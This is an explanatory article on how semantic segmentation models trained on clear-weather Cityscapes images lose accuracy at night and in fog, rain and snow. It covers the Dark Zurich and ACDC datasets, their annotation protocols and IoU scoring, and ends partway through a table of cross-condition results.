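# Driving-scene segmentation at night, in fog and in rain: what Cityscapes, Dark Zurich and ACDC show about failures under distribution shift

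## Driving-scene segmentation, its scores and distribution shift

Semantic segmentation is the task of assigning a class, such as road, person or sky, to every pixel of an image. It is one of the standard ways that research on automated driving turns camera images into something a vehicle can act on. Most models for road scenes are trained on photographs taken on clear days, and they lose much of their accuracy at night, in fog, in rain and in snow. Researchers often measure that loss on two sets of labelled images. Dark Zurich covers night, and ACDC (the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences) covers all four conditions. Both use the classes of Cityscapes, an older daytime dataset on which many of the tested models were trained.

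A segmentation model computes one score per class for each pixel in a camera frame. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that sum to one. The class with the highest probability becomes the pixel's label, and that probability usually serves as the model's confidence. A Cityscapes frame measures 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, so the model labels about two million pixels per frame. The labels do not separate individuals, so two pedestrians who overlap in the image form a single "person" region.

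The classes suggest how a vehicle can use the map. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) defines road as the surface on which cars usually drive, sidewalk as the surface for pedestrians and cyclists, and terrain as grass, soil or sand that cars should stay off. It divides humans into persons, who move on their own legs, and riders, who rely on a device to move. A program that plans the car's path can use such a map to find where the drivable surface ends and whether somebody is standing on it. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) gives a missed pedestrian as its example of a fatal error for this kind of decision-making system. However, a segmentation score measures only pixel errors, and several further steps separate such an error from a crash.

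### Cityscapes

The Cityscapes team drove a car with a stereo camera behind the windscreen through 50 cities, most of them in Germany, over several months of spring, summer and autumn. Cityscapes' *dataset overview* lists the conditions as daytime with good or medium weather. Cordts and colleagues thought heavy rain and snow called for specialised techniques and datasets, so they left them out, a gap that ACDC later filled.

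From the recordings, the team picked 5,000 frames in 27 cities for fine labelling. Annotators drew polygons from back to front, for example sky, building, tree and then parked car. Each new shape covered part of the one behind it, so nobody had to trace a shared boundary twice. Each image took more than an hour and a half, including quality control. The other 23 cities supplied 20,000 coarsely labelled images as extra training material, at under seven minutes each. Some labelling conventions affect the scores. Foreground objects are labelled without holes, so sky visible between the leaves of a tree counts as vegetation, and the view through a car window counts as car. Annotators labelled anything they couldn't identify as void, and the scoring skips those pixels, which becomes a problem when half the picture is dark.

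As a check, different annotators labelled the same 30 images twice. They agreed on 96% of the pixels, and on 98% when void pixels were excluded. This agreement mostly reflects large surfaces. According to the pixel counts in *Adding Seemingly Uninformative Labels Helps in Low Data Regimes* (2020), road covers about a third of Cityscapes and persons only about 1%, so two annotators could disagree about every person in the dataset and still agree on 98% of the pixels.

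Cityscapes defines 30 classes but leaves the rare ones out of the scoring, so 19 count. Eight of these are people and vehicles: person, rider, bicycle, motorcycle, car, bus, truck and train. The other eleven make up the setting: road, sidewalk, terrain, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic sign, traffic light, vegetation and sky. The finely annotated images are divided into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. All images from a city go into the same set, so no test image comes from a city used for training. The test labels are secret, and research groups upload their predictions to a server that scores them.

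Cityscapes became the usual training set largely because of its size. The earlier datasets CamVid and KITTI each had around 700 labelled frames from a single city (Cambridge and Karlsruhe, respectively). *A Survey on Deep Learning-based Architectures for Semantic Segmentation on 2D images* (2019) gives their small scale as the main reason Cityscapes overshadowed them. SYNTHIA was large enough, with more than 13,000 images, but they were computer-generated. Models trained on Cityscapes also worked well on other datasets, at least in daylight. Cordts and colleagues trained a fully convolutional network, an early segmentation design, only on Cityscapes and tested it on CamVid, where its average recall was 72.6%, against 62.9% for the best published result. On two versions of KITTI, it scored nine points above the best published result on one and one point below it on the other.

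Convenience then helped keep Cityscapes in use. De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023) chose it as the training set for *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* because trained weights were already available. ACDC uses the same 19 classes, so anyone can run an unmodified Cityscapes model on its images.

### Intersection over union

The simplest score, the share of pixels with the right label, works badly on streets. Road, buildings and vegetation fill most of the frame, and a model can do well on those while it misses everyone in the road. The standard measure takes each class separately and divides the overlap of prediction and truth by their union:

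IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP (true positives) counts the pixels of the class that the model labelled correctly. FP (false positives) counts the pixels that the model wrongly assigned to the class, and FN (false negatives) counts the pixels of the class that it assigned to something else. The mIoU is the mean IoU over all classes. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (Wang, Berman and colleagues, 2023) traces its spread to PASCAL VOC, an early recognition challenge, which adopted it in 2008. The challenge's previous measure averaged the accuracy per class and ignored false positives, so a model could label far too much of an image as person without lowering its score for that class.

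In a hypothetical image of 1,000 pixels, 950 are road and 50 are person. Model A labels 30 of the person pixels correctly and the other 20 as road. It also labels 10 road pixels as person. For the person class, TP = 30, FP = 10 and FN = 20. For the road class, TP = 940, FP = 20 and FN = 10. Model B labels the entire image as road.

| | IoU, road | IoU, person | mIoU | Correct pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
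| Model A | 940/970 = 96.9% | 30/60 = 50.0% | 73.5% | 97.0% |
| Model B | 950/1,000 = 95.0% | 0/50 = 0% | 47.5% | 95.0% |

Model B misses the only pedestrian in the picture. Its share of correct pixels is two points lower than Model A's, and its mIoU is 26 points lower.

Cordts and colleagues tested something close to Model B on the real data. They found the most frequent class at each pixel position in the training labels and used that fixed map as the prediction for every test image. It scored 80.0% on road and zero on 13 of the 19 classes, with a mean of 10.1% across all 19.

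Rare classes therefore have a large effect on mIoU. *Decomposition Sampling for Efficient Region Annotations in Active Learning* (2025) reports that motorcycles take up 0.27% as many pixels in Cityscapes as road does, yet each of the two classes supplies one nineteenth of the mIoU. If a model's IoU for motorcycle falls from 80% to 20%, its mIoU falls by 60/19, or about 3.2 points. The same fall in IoU for road would lower mIoU by the same amount, although failing to find the road has very different consequences for a car. The mean also gives fence the same weight as person, regardless of how dangerous the errors are.

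The mIoU weights classes equally, but large objects dominate within each class because pixels are counted over all the images of a test set before each IoU is calculated. Wang and colleagues give the example of a Cityscapes car whose side mirror covers around 2,000 pixels, while a more distant car covers about 1,000 in total. Missing the distant car entirely lowers the score less than missing the nearer car's mirror. Cityscapes' *Benchmark Suite* therefore also reports an instance-level score, iIoU, which gives more weight to the pixels of small objects. The two scores can differ considerably even when no model is involved. When Cordts and colleagues shrank the true labels by a factor of eight, enlarged them again and scored them as predictions, the mIoU was 90.7% and the mean iIoU was 82.8%. Wang and colleagues observe that recent studies seldom report scores per image or per object. A published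 IoU for person therefore describes nearby people better than distant ones.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In driving scenes, darkness, fog, wet asphalt or a different camera can change how the same objects look, which is called covariate shift. The mix of classes can change too, with more trucks, fewer pedestrians or no sidewalks, which is called label shift. Some places also have objects that fit none of the model's classes.

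Even within Cityscapes, scores can differ by several points between one kind of fair daylight and another. Cordts and colleagues trained a network on the 500 validation images and found that it scored 3.8 points higher on test images from late in the year than on the whole test set. They suspected that the soft light of cloudy autumn days was the reason. To check, they sorted the images by outside temperature, and the network scored 4.5 points higher on the cold ones and 0.9 lower on the warm ones. This evidence is indirect because temperature is only a stand-in for cloud.

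The clearest example of a change in the class mix is *IDD* (2018), a dataset of Indian roads in which most vehicle classes have five to ten times as many pixels as in Cityscapes, and there are new classes such as autorickshaw. European datasets differ less. KITTI's suburbs have fewer people and more greenery than the inner cities of Cityscapes, and CamVid has more sky because its cameras had a taller field of view. In *Undoing the Damage of Label Shift for Cross-domain Semantic Segmentation*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2022) argue that adaptation research has overlooked this kind of shift although it is common, and that the shift biases the classifier towards the class frequencies of its training data.

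Label shift can also lower an IoU even when the model recognises things exactly as well as before. Model A from the example finds 60% of person pixels and mistakes about 1% of road pixels for person. On an emptier street, with 10 person pixels in 1,000, the same rates give TP = 6 and FN = 4, while FP stays at about 10 because there is about as much road as before. The IoU for person drops from 50% to 30%.

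Besides bad weather and darkness, ACDC differs from Cityscapes in having Swiss roads, a different camera, and some highways and countryside. The gap between a model's scores on the two datasets therefore can't be attributed to weather and darkness alone.

### A Cityscapes model at night

When a model trained only on Cityscapes is used on streets at night, Cityscapes is the source domain, the labelled data the model learned from, and the night streets are the target domain, where it has to work. Sakaridis and colleagues tested a 2018 network, DeepLabv2, in this setting on the night images of ACDC. Without adaptation, it reached an mIoU of 30.1%. Researchers call this a source-only model, and its score is the baseline that any remedy has to beat.

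The same network reached 45.4% when trained on labelled night images instead. This result is called the oracle because the network had labels that the other methods must do without. It is a rough upper limit that better methods may well exceed, since it reflects only one network trained on one set of labels. ACDC has only 400 night images for training, and HRNet, a newer and stronger network, reached 63.2% with the same labels.

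Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) trains a model on labelled Cityscapes images together with unlabelled night images. Night images are cheap to collect with a camera on a car, but labelling them is expensive because drawing the polygons takes hours. The best UDA method in the ACDC test, FDA, adapts the images through their Fourier spectrum and brought DeepLabv2 to 37.1%. That closes a little under half of the gap between the source-only model and the oracle (7.0 of 15.3 points).

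UDA assumes that the developer knows which conditions the model will meet and has images of them. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (Schwonberg and Gottschalk, 2025) defines domain generalisation as having neither access to the target domains nor knowledge of them, while aiming to work on several unseen ones. In the running example, no night images would be used before the test. The same is true of a source-only model, but a generalisation method changes the training or the network so that the model also works in other domains. This is a more realistic requirement than UDA's for a car that may meet fog one day and snow another, and in theory a harder one.

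All these scores depend on the network underneath. Segmentation networks usually consist of a backbone, which turns the image into features, and a decoder, which turns the features into a label map. Five families recur in the literature on adverse conditions:

- DeepLab uses atrous convolutions, filters with gaps between their sample points that take in a wider area without lowering the resolution; version 2 is the network of the running case, and version 3+ adds a decoder.
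- RefineNet joins branches of different resolutions, so that coarse context and fine detail both reach the output.
- HRNet keeps a high-resolution version of the features throughout; it scored 80.4% on Cityscapes, where the best entry of 2016 had 67.1%, and only 20.6% on ACDC's night images when Cityscapes was all it had learned from.
- SegFormer is a transformer, a network whose self-attention lets each part of the image draw on every other part, and it comes in six sizes from B0 to B5.
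- DINOv2-based models take as their backbone a vision foundation model, a large network that has already learned from a broad collection of images, and fine-tune it for segmentation; Schwonberg and Gottschalk describe a shift of the whole generalisation field towards foundation models, and *Rein++* (2025) applies them to generalisation and adaptation alike.

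## How the night, fog and rain datasets were recorded and labelled

A segmentation test set needs a correct class for nearly every pixel, and annotators often can't supply one for a photograph taken in the dark. A black area above the street lamps may be sky, a wooded hillside or the upper floors of a building. Underexposure, noise and motion blur remove the outlines that annotators trace in daytime images, and dense fog hides distant objects.

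Leaving hard-to-see areas void, as in Cityscapes, hardly matters on clear days, but at night it excludes from scoring the pixels a model is most likely to get wrong. Suppose a night image has 1,000 pixels, of which 700 are easy to see and 300 are nearly black, and a model labels 90% of the easy pixels and 40% of the dark ones correctly. Its accuracy is 75% over the whole image, but 90% if the test skips the dark pixels.

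Annotators can also guess, as seems to have happened in BDD100K, a large American driving dataset with 345 finely labelled night images. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool inspected those images for *Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2019) and found severe labelling errors in about 70% of them. The errors were worst in dark regions, where sky was often labelled as building. Wrong labels of this kind do more damage than missing ones, because a model gains points for mistaking black sky for a building and loses points on both classes for identifying the sky correctly.

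The 70% figure comes from a single inspection by a team that was introducing its own night dataset. The same researchers still wanted to use BDD100K as an extra test, so they checked the labels by hand. In *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2020), they kept the 87 of 345 images, about a quarter, that they judged free of obvious errors.

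### The first fog and night test sets

The early test sets of real fog and darkness were tiny. Foggy Driving has 101 labelled images, Foggy Zurich has 40 and Nighttime Driving has 50. (Foggy Cityscapes is much larger, but its fog is computer-generated and lies over the clear Cityscapes images.) For night scenes, Sakaridis and colleagues compared what was available in 2020, including their own Dark Zurich:

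| Dataset | Labelled night images | Classes | Outlines | Reliable labels, in their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildDash | 13 | 19 | Fine | Yes |
| Nighttime Driving | 50 | 19 | Coarse | Yes |
| Raincouver | 95 | 3 | Coarse | Yes |
| Dark Zurich | 201 | 19 | Fine | Yes |
| BDD100K | 345 | 19 | Fine | No |

Besides Dark Zurich, only one dataset had fine outlines, all 19 classes and reliable labels, and it had 13 night images. Coarse outlines are quicker to draw, but they usually leave an unlabelled margin around each object. Thin objects such as poles and distant signs fall mostly within that margin, so a test with coarse outlines is a poor measure of how well a model segments them.

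Even 201 images can be too few to score the rarer classes reliably. The 2019 paper's adapted model scored 0.0% on buses in the Dark Zurich test set, but Sakaridis and colleagues measured 56.2% for the same model on ACDC's night images, which are several times as numerous. The most likely explanation is that the Dark Zurich test images contain hardly any buses. The model's mIoU was almost the same on both sets, at 42.0% and 42.9%. The 56-point difference on buses alone would raise mIoU by about three points, so several other classes must have scored lower on ACDC.

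### Dark Zurich

Dark Zurich was designed so that annotators who can't make out what a night photograph shows can look at the same place by day. The team drove several laps through separate parts of Zurich, repeating each lap in daylight, at twilight and at night within one day. A GoPro Hero 5 action camera at the top of the front windshield filmed in 1080p, while a GPS receiver logged the car's position. The car followed the same route each time it repeated a lap, so the camera pointed in roughly the same direction whenever it passed a given spot.

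The test images came from one lap and the validation images from another. The team sampled the remaining laps at one frame per second, which gave 3,041 day, 2,920 twilight and 2,416 night images. These images have no labels and are used to train adaptation methods. The team included twilight images because its own method adapts a daytime model first to twilight and then to night.

On the validation and test laps, the team took a night frame every 50 metres or every 20 seconds, whichever came first. This spacing avoids long runs of near-identical pictures when the car is waiting at a light. The first edition had 151 test images, and the 2020 edition added the 50 validation images. Each of these 201 frames is paired with a daytime image.

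The software pairs each night image with the daytime image recorded at the nearest GPS position. The two images show the same place but don't line up pixel for pixel. When Sakaridis and colleagues tried to compute the exact shift of the camera between twilight images and their daytime partners, their software found fewer than 14 reliable matching points in 1,852 of 2,920 pairs, so they had to use a cruder alignment. The change in light probably contributed, as well as the change in viewpoint. An annotator can cope with a shift of a metre or two because she only has to see what stands where, but such a shift makes it harder for a program to copy daytime labels onto a dark image.

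The annotator labelled each night image in two steps. First, she looked only at the night image and marked as valid every region that she could assign without doubt to one of the 19 Cityscapes classes, or that clearly belonged to none of them. She marked everything else as invalid, which produced a binary mask for each image, called the invalid mask. Second, she drew the class labels with the daytime image beside her. She could now assign a class to many of the invalid regions, but they stayed marked as invalid. Because the two camera positions differed slightly, she drew these regions conservatively and left a strip unlabelled where the true border was uncertain. Regions that she could not identify even with the daytime image got no label and are excluded from scoring.

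The 201 images have 366.8 million labelled pixels, and 90.2 million of them, about a quarter, are invalid. If annotators had left unreadable regions void, none of these invalid pixels would have had a semantic label.

The first edition of the set had only the test images, and 56.7 million of its 272.2 million labelled pixels (21%) were invalid. If the team left those labels unchanged, subtracting these counts from the later edition's totals gives 33.5 million invalid pixels out of 94.6 million (35%) for the 50 validation images. Researchers who choose their settings on the validation images would then be tuning on pictures with considerably larger unreadable areas than those in the test images.

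To check the labels, two different people annotated each of 20 images. They agreed on the class of 93.5% of the labelled pixels, compared with 98% in a similar check on Cityscapes with void excluded. Their invalid masks agreed on 95% of the pixels, but only about a quarter of the labelled pixels are invalid. If the 20 images are typical, the two annotators' invalid regions therefore overlap with an IoU of roughly 80%. People mostly agree on which areas are too dark to read, but where the edge of such an area lies is partly a matter of judgement.

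### How the ACDC team recorded its images

The same three researchers then extended the method to fog, rain and snow. They made all the ACDC recordings in Switzerland, each in a single adverse condition, and kept only the stretches where that condition was intense. ACDC has 4,006 labelled adverse-condition images: 1,000 each for fog, rain and snow, and 1,006 for night.

Each ACDC recording covers one condition, so a researcher can test a model on rain without darkness interfering, but real drivers also meet rain at night. ACDC keeps only the intense stretches, which makes the test harder than an ordinary wet day, so its rain score shouldn't be taken as the accuracy a car would have whenever it rains. The dataset was also designed to have nearly equal numbers of images for each condition. Night makes up a quarter of the images, although in most places people drive in the dark far more often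 than in dense fog.

The camera was again a GoPro. The team mounted it outside, in front of the windshield, at night and in normal conditions, and behind the windshield in fog, rain and snow. A rainy ACDC image can therefore include drops and reflections on the windshield, while its clear partner was taken without a windshield in front of the camera. This is fairly realistic for a test of driving systems, since many cars have their camera behind the windshield, but comparing the two images measures the combined effect of the rain and the glass.

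Cityscapes and ACDC were both recorded in central Europe, which rules out differences as large as those between German and Indian streets. Sakaridis and colleagues argue that recording ACDC in Switzerland therefore removes geography as a cause of the difference between the datasets and isolates the effect of the visual conditions. That claim is too strong, because the datasets also differ in camera and type of road.

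Every adverse image has a partner that shows the same place in normal conditions. Dark Zurich, the earlier dataset, pairs images by nearest GPS position. This can fail when a route passes the same junction twice, because the nearest image may come from the other pass, with the camera pointing down a different street. ACDC matches whole drives instead of single images. It minimizes the total distance between matched images while keeping them in the same order in both drives. If adverse image 7 is matched to clear image 12, adverse image 8 can only be matched to clear image 12 or a later one.

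In formal terms, let d(i, j) be the distance between the position of adverse image i and that of clear image j. The program fills in a table of costs, where C(i, j) is the lowest total distance for the first i adverse images if image i has clear image j as its partner:

C(1, j) = d(1, j)

C(i, j) = min over k ≤ j of C(i − 1, k) + d(i, j)

The program then takes the smallest entry in the last row and works backwards through the table to recover the matched pairs. This technique, called dynamic programming, finds the best ordered matching without trying every combination.

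A hypothetical route shows why the order helps. A car passes a junction, drives around a block and returns to the same junction. Each drive has three images: the first pass, the far side of the block and the second pass. GPS errors put the first adverse image 3 metres from the clear image of the first pass and only 1 metre from the clear image of the second. The other two adverse images are each 2 metres from their correct partners. A nearest-position search wrongly pairs the first adverse image with the second pass. Under the ordering rule, that pairing would also force the adverse image from the far side of the block to match the second pass, perhaps 200 metres away. The distances would then total about 203 metres, compared with 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 metres for the correct matching, so the program selects the correct one.

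The team divided the images geographically, so that training, validation and test images come from different areas. There are 1,600 images for training, 406 for validation and 2,000 for testing. According to *BTSeg* (2023), an adaptation paper, each condition has 400 training and 500 test images, with 100 for validation (106 at night). About half of the labelled images are in the test set, a much larger share than in Cityscapes. This makes test scores steadier but leaves few images for training on a single condition. As with Cityscapes, research groups upload their predictions to a server for scoring.

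### Two stages of annotation

ACDC's annotators also worked in two stages, but in the second stage they had both the matched clear image and the original video of the drive in adverse conditions.

For example, a night frame may show a black patch behind a row of parked cars on an unlit street. At stage 1, the annotator sees only this frame. She labels the road in the headlights, the cars and a lit shopfront. She can't tell whether the patch is a building, a wall or a hedge, so she leaves it blank, and the mask marks it as invalid.

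At stage 2, the annotator opens the clear image, which shows a garden wall with a hedge above it. She labels 3,000 pixels as wall and 5,500 as vegetation, and leaves 1,500 blank because she can't place the border between the two exactly. The invalid mask doesn't change, so the 8,500 labelled pixels now have a class but are still marked invalid. The other 1,500 are excluded from scoring.

Suppose a model labels the whole patch as building. This would not lower its score if the annotators had stopped after stage 1. With the stage 2 labels, the model has 3,000 false negatives for wall and 5,500 for vegetation, as well as 8,500 false positives for building.

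The clear image helps annotators label static objects such as walls and hedges, but it is little use for a pedestrian in dark clothes who wasn't there when the team recorded it. The video can help if the headlights catch the pedestrian a second later, because the annotator can then go back and label the figure in the earlier frame. Dark Zurich's protocol offered only the daytime photograph, so a person who was invisible in the night frame would usually have stayed unlabelled. Its invalid regions therefore probably test the segmentation of buildings, vegetation and sky much better than that of people, whom a car most needs to detect.

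Sakaridis and colleagues limited stage 2 to 20 minutes per image, excluding quality control. They told annotators to label traffic participants first, then distant or unclear objects that the conditions had affected most. The complete annotation took 3.3 hours per image on average, about twice as long as for a finely labelled Cityscapes image. The total for 4,006 images was roughly 13,000 hours.

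The pixel counts show how much the second stage added. The Dark Zurich percentages below are calculated from the team's published counts and the frame size of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels.

| Share of all pixels | Dark Zurich (night only) | ACDC (all four conditions) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and labelled | 66% | 84.9% |
| Invalid but labelled | 22% | 7.5% |
| Unlabelled | 12% | 7.5% |

In ACDC, about 15% of the pixels had no class after stage 1, and stage 2 assigned a class to half of them. Some of the other half may also be recoverable, since the annotators had limited time. Invalid pixels occur across the classes and make up more than 5% of the labelled pixels in most of them. Dark Zurich has a larger share of invalid pixels, which is consistent with all its images being taken at night, although the annotators' habits may also differ between the two projects.

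It is debatable whether a model should lose points on a pixel that no person could read from the same image. A car has to decide where to drive even when the image is too dark to read, so errors there matter. A network might also use differences in brightness too faint for an annotator to see. But a model can get such pixels right by guessing from the usual layout of a street, and confident guesses about unlit road are dangerous. The invalid mask lets researchers treat these pixels separately, for instance by accepting "unknown" as a correct answer.

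On both Dark Zurich and ACDC, the ordinary mIoU counts labelled invalid pixels the same way as valid ones. About a quarter of the scored pixels in Dark Zurich are invalid, meaning that a careful annotator declined to label them from the night image alone. Some of the shortfall in a night mIoU therefore comes from information missing from the image, which is one reason to compare a score with an oracle's rather than with 100%.

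### The extended edition of ACDC

The first edition of ACDC paired every adverse image with a clear one but did not label the clear images. *BTSeg* therefore trained on labels that a Cityscapes-trained model predicted for them. This is reasonable for training, since such models work well in daylight, but a test on those labels would mostly measure agreement with the model that made them.

A later, extended edition of ACDC adds human labels for 1,503 of the clear images. With the 4,006 adverse images, 5,509 of the 8,012 images are now labelled. Researchers can therefore test the same model on clear and adverse images of the same Swiss streets, taken with the same type of camera, which is a cleaner comparison than Cityscapes against ACDC. The traffic still differs between the two drives, and in fog, rain and snow the camera's position relative to the windshield also differs.

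The extended edition has panoptic labels, which give every pixel a class and also separate individual objects such as cars and people. The dataset can therefore be used for object detection and instance segmentation. It can also be used to count how many people a model misses, which can't be worked out from the pixel totals used to compute IoU.

### WildDash 2 and other datasets

ACDC's method requires somebody to drive every route at least twice, which limits it to places the team can easily revisit. For WildDash 2, Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues instead collected frames from public dashcam videos recorded in more than 150 countries (*Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*). They searched for difficult scenes and neglected regions, and more than 2,000 frames come from areas such as Africa, the Middle East and Oceania. The dataset has 5,032 scenes, compared with around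 220 in the first WildDash, and no two frames overlap directly.

For each frame, the team rated the severity of ten visual hazards as none, low or high. The hazards include blur, underexposure, overexposure, things covering the road, a dirty or reflecting windshield, and particles in the air (fog, rain or snow). Researchers can then compare a model's scores on frames with and without a given hazard. Unlike in ACDC, several hazards can occur in one frame, as on a real drive, so it is harder to tell which one caused an error.

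Despite its size, WildDash 2 has less bad weather than ACDC. Particles are visible in only 6.3% of the frames, or about 320, and severe in about 100. This undercounts the rain because, as Zendel and colleagues explain, many still images of rain show no drops in the air or have the water on the windshield, which counts as a different hazard. Severe underexposure affects 6.7% of the frames, or about 340. WildDash 2 is therefore better for testing whether a model works in unfamiliar places and with unfamiliar cameras, while ACDC has more images of any single weather condition.

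The team also merged the label rules of Cityscapes, IDD and Mapillary Vistas, a worldwide dataset of mostly clear daytime images, into one list of 80 categories. The public leaderboard uses 26 classes, including the 19 from Cityscapes. While relabelling the older datasets, the team found mistakes unrelated to visibility. Under the rules of both Cityscapes and Mapillary Vistas, a pickup is a truck, but 2,654 pickups in Mapillary Vistas and 12 in Cityscapes were labelled "car".

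WildDash 2 has no images from a second drive in clear conditions, so annotators had no clear image to show them what was in dark areas. It handles unreadable input mainly at the level of whole images. Its benchmark includes images that a driving system should never receive, such as abstract paintings of traffic or an indoor volleyball match, and rewards models for marking the unknown areas as invalid.

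NightCity covers only night scenes. It has 4,297 labelled images from several cities, more than twenty times as many as Dark Zurich, but does not pair them with daytime images of the same places.

David Bruggemann and colleagues assembled a test set called ACG from images in WildDash 2, Foggy Zurich, Foggy Driving and BDD100K. According to *BTSeg*, it has 121 images with fog, 225 with rain, 276 with snow and 300 at night, and some show two conditions at once, such as rain in the dark. ACDC's one-condition rule excludes such combinations. However, different teams made ACG's labels under different rules.

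Other datasets add further sensors. IDD-AW, from the Indian research institute IIIT, pairs each of its 5,000 labelled images of rain, fog, low light and snow with a near-infrared image. MUSES, by Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues, has panoptic labels for 2,500 images, with synchronised recordings from several types of sensor. A sensor that records at the same moment as the camera can register a pedestrian standing in the dark, who would not appear in a photograph from another day.

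## How far clear-weather models fall on real adverse images

In 2021, Sakaridis and colleagues tested five Cityscapes-trained networks on ACDC's test images without adapting them to bad weather. The table gives each network's mIoU in per cent. DANet is a convolutional network with attention modules.

| Trained on Cityscapes only | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
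| DeepLabv3+ | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 41.6 |
| DeepLabv2 | 33.5 | 30.1 | 44.5 | 40.2 | 38.0 |
| HRNet | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| DANet | 34.7 | 19.1 | 41.5 | 33.3 | 33.1 |

The last column isn't the average of the other four, because it pools the pixels from all conditions.

All five networks did worst at night and best in rain. HRNet, which had scored 80.4% on Cityscapes, lost about 60 points at night and 36 even in rain. A high Cityscapes score did not predict how well a network would do at night. HRNet fell behind older networks, including DeepLabv2, which had reached only 65.1% on the Cityscapes validation images but beat HRNet by 9.5 points at night and 5 points in snow.

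The order changed when the networks were trained on ACDC's labels. HRNet then came first with 75.0% over all conditions, followed by DeepLabv3+ with 70.0%, RefineNet with 65.3% and DeepLabv2 with 55.3%. Sakaridis and colleagues suspect that a network with HRNet's capacity can overfit to Cityscapes, learning details that don't hold in other datasets. To test this, they trained one HRNet on both datasets. It scored 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC, about as well as two networks trained on one dataset each.

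So a single HRNet can handle both datasets if it is trained on labels from both. This is consistent with overfitting, but it doesn't show that the Cityscapes-only version did poorly because it overfit. The five networks were also already trained, probably by different methods, and the training method may matter as much as the network's design.

### What labelled adverse images recover

The HRNet trained on ACDC's 1,600 labelled training images can serve as an oracle for the one trained on Cityscapes. Comparing the two splits the loss into a part that labels recover and a part that remains:

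| HRNet | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Cityscapes (mIoU, %) | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 |
| Trained on all ACDC conditions (mIoU, %) | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 |
| Points lost, counted from 80.4% | 42.0 | 59.8 | 35.6 | 45.3 |
| Points recovered with ACDC labels | 36.3 | 44.7 | 32.9 | 41.2 |
| Points still missing | 5.7 | 15.1 | 2.7 | 4.1 |

Training on suitable labeled examples recovers about 45 of the 60 points lost at night, 36 of the 42 lost in fog, and 33 of the 36 lost in rain. The architecture and the test images are the same, so most of the loss came from what the network had learned.

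The gap in the last row depends heavily on the network, so it doesn't measure the damage that darkness or fog does to the image itself. DeepLabv2 fell 35 points at night, from 65.1% to 30.1%, and training on ACDC raised it only to 45.3%, about 20 points below where it started. HRNet labeled the same photographs, so information that the camera failed to record can't explain the difference between the two networks.

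The remainder also depends on the number of labels. DeepLabv2 reached 47.1% over all conditions with 100 labelled ACDC images, 49.3% with 200 and 55.3% with all 1,600. Each doubling added roughly two points, with no sign of levelling off. A larger ACDC would probably have raised the oracle's score, and some of HRNet's 15 missing points may reflect a shortage of labelled night images. Adding the whole Cityscapes training set did not change HRNet's ACDC score, so clear images are no substitute for labelled adverse ones.

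The other networks trained on all four conditions had these supervised ceilings:

| Trained on all ACDC conditions | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | 65.7 | 55.5 | 68.7 | 65.9 |
| DeepLabv2 | 54.5 | 45.3 | 59.3 | 57.1 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 69.1 | 60.9 | 74.1 | 69.6 |

For every network, including HRNet, the night ceiling is 8 to 10 points below the fog ceiling, which is the next lowest. This gap varies much less across networks than the scores themselves do, which suggests that the night images are harder for reasons that have little to do with the choice of network, such as their invalid regions.

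HRNet scored higher in every condition when trained on fog, night, rain and snow together than when trained on that condition alone, though the gain was smallest at night. With training on only the 400 night images, it scored 63.2% at night, 2.1 points less than the version trained on all four conditions. In fog, rain and snow, the gap was 4 to 6 points.

### Weather, camera and place

Training on ACDC's labels adapts a network to bad weather, but also to a GoPro camera, Swiss roads and a different mix of classes. The points it recovers therefore can't all be attributed to better handling of the weather.

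Let C stand for the score that the Cityscapes-trained HRNet would reach on clear daytime images of ACDC's streets. Its loss at night is then the sum of two parts:

80.4 − 20.6 = (80.4 − C) + (C − 20.6)

The drop due to the new camera, the new roads and the different mix of classes is 80.4 − C, and the further drop due to night is C − 20.6. C can be measured directly on the labelled clear images in the extended edition of ACDC.

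The supplement to *Contrastive Model Adaptation for Cross Condition Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) shows the output of a Cityscapes-trained SegFormer on adverse ACDC images beside its output on matching clear images. The output is generally more accurate on the clear images, which confirms that the weather does harm even when the camera and place stay the same. The comparison is visual and covers only a handful of images, so it doesn't measure how many points accuracy drops.

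In *LiDSeg*, Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues (2026) train partly on simulated fog because they consider it nearly impossible to record perfectly aligned clear and adverse images when the traffic differs each time. Perfect alignment matters when a network has to compare two images pixel by pixel, but much less for estimating C, which only requires average scores over many images of the same streets.

The rain scores give a lower bound for C. HRNet reached 44.8% on ACDC's rainy images, which come from the same type of camera and the same country as the night images. Clear images are presumably no harder than rainy ones, so C should be at least 45%, and night then accounts for at least 24 of the 60 lost points. The windshield can't explain why HRNet scored lower at night than in rain, since the team filmed rain through the glass and night from outside it. Different routes and traffic in the two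 sets of recordings could explain some of the gap.

That leaves up to 36 points that could come from either darkness or the camera and location. The same argument gives no useful limit for rain.

### Training in one condition and testing in another

Sakaridis and colleagues trained DeepLabv3+ separately on each of the four ACDC conditions, with 400 images each time, and tested every version on all four. Each column of the table is one trained version, starting with the one trained on Cityscapes.

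| Test images | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained in fog | Trained at night | Trained in rain | Trained in snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 45.7 | 68.7 | 58.5 | 65.2 | 59.2 |
| Night | 25.0 | 40.7 | 59.2 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| Rain | 50.0 | 63.5 | 55.6 | 73.5 | 69.3 |
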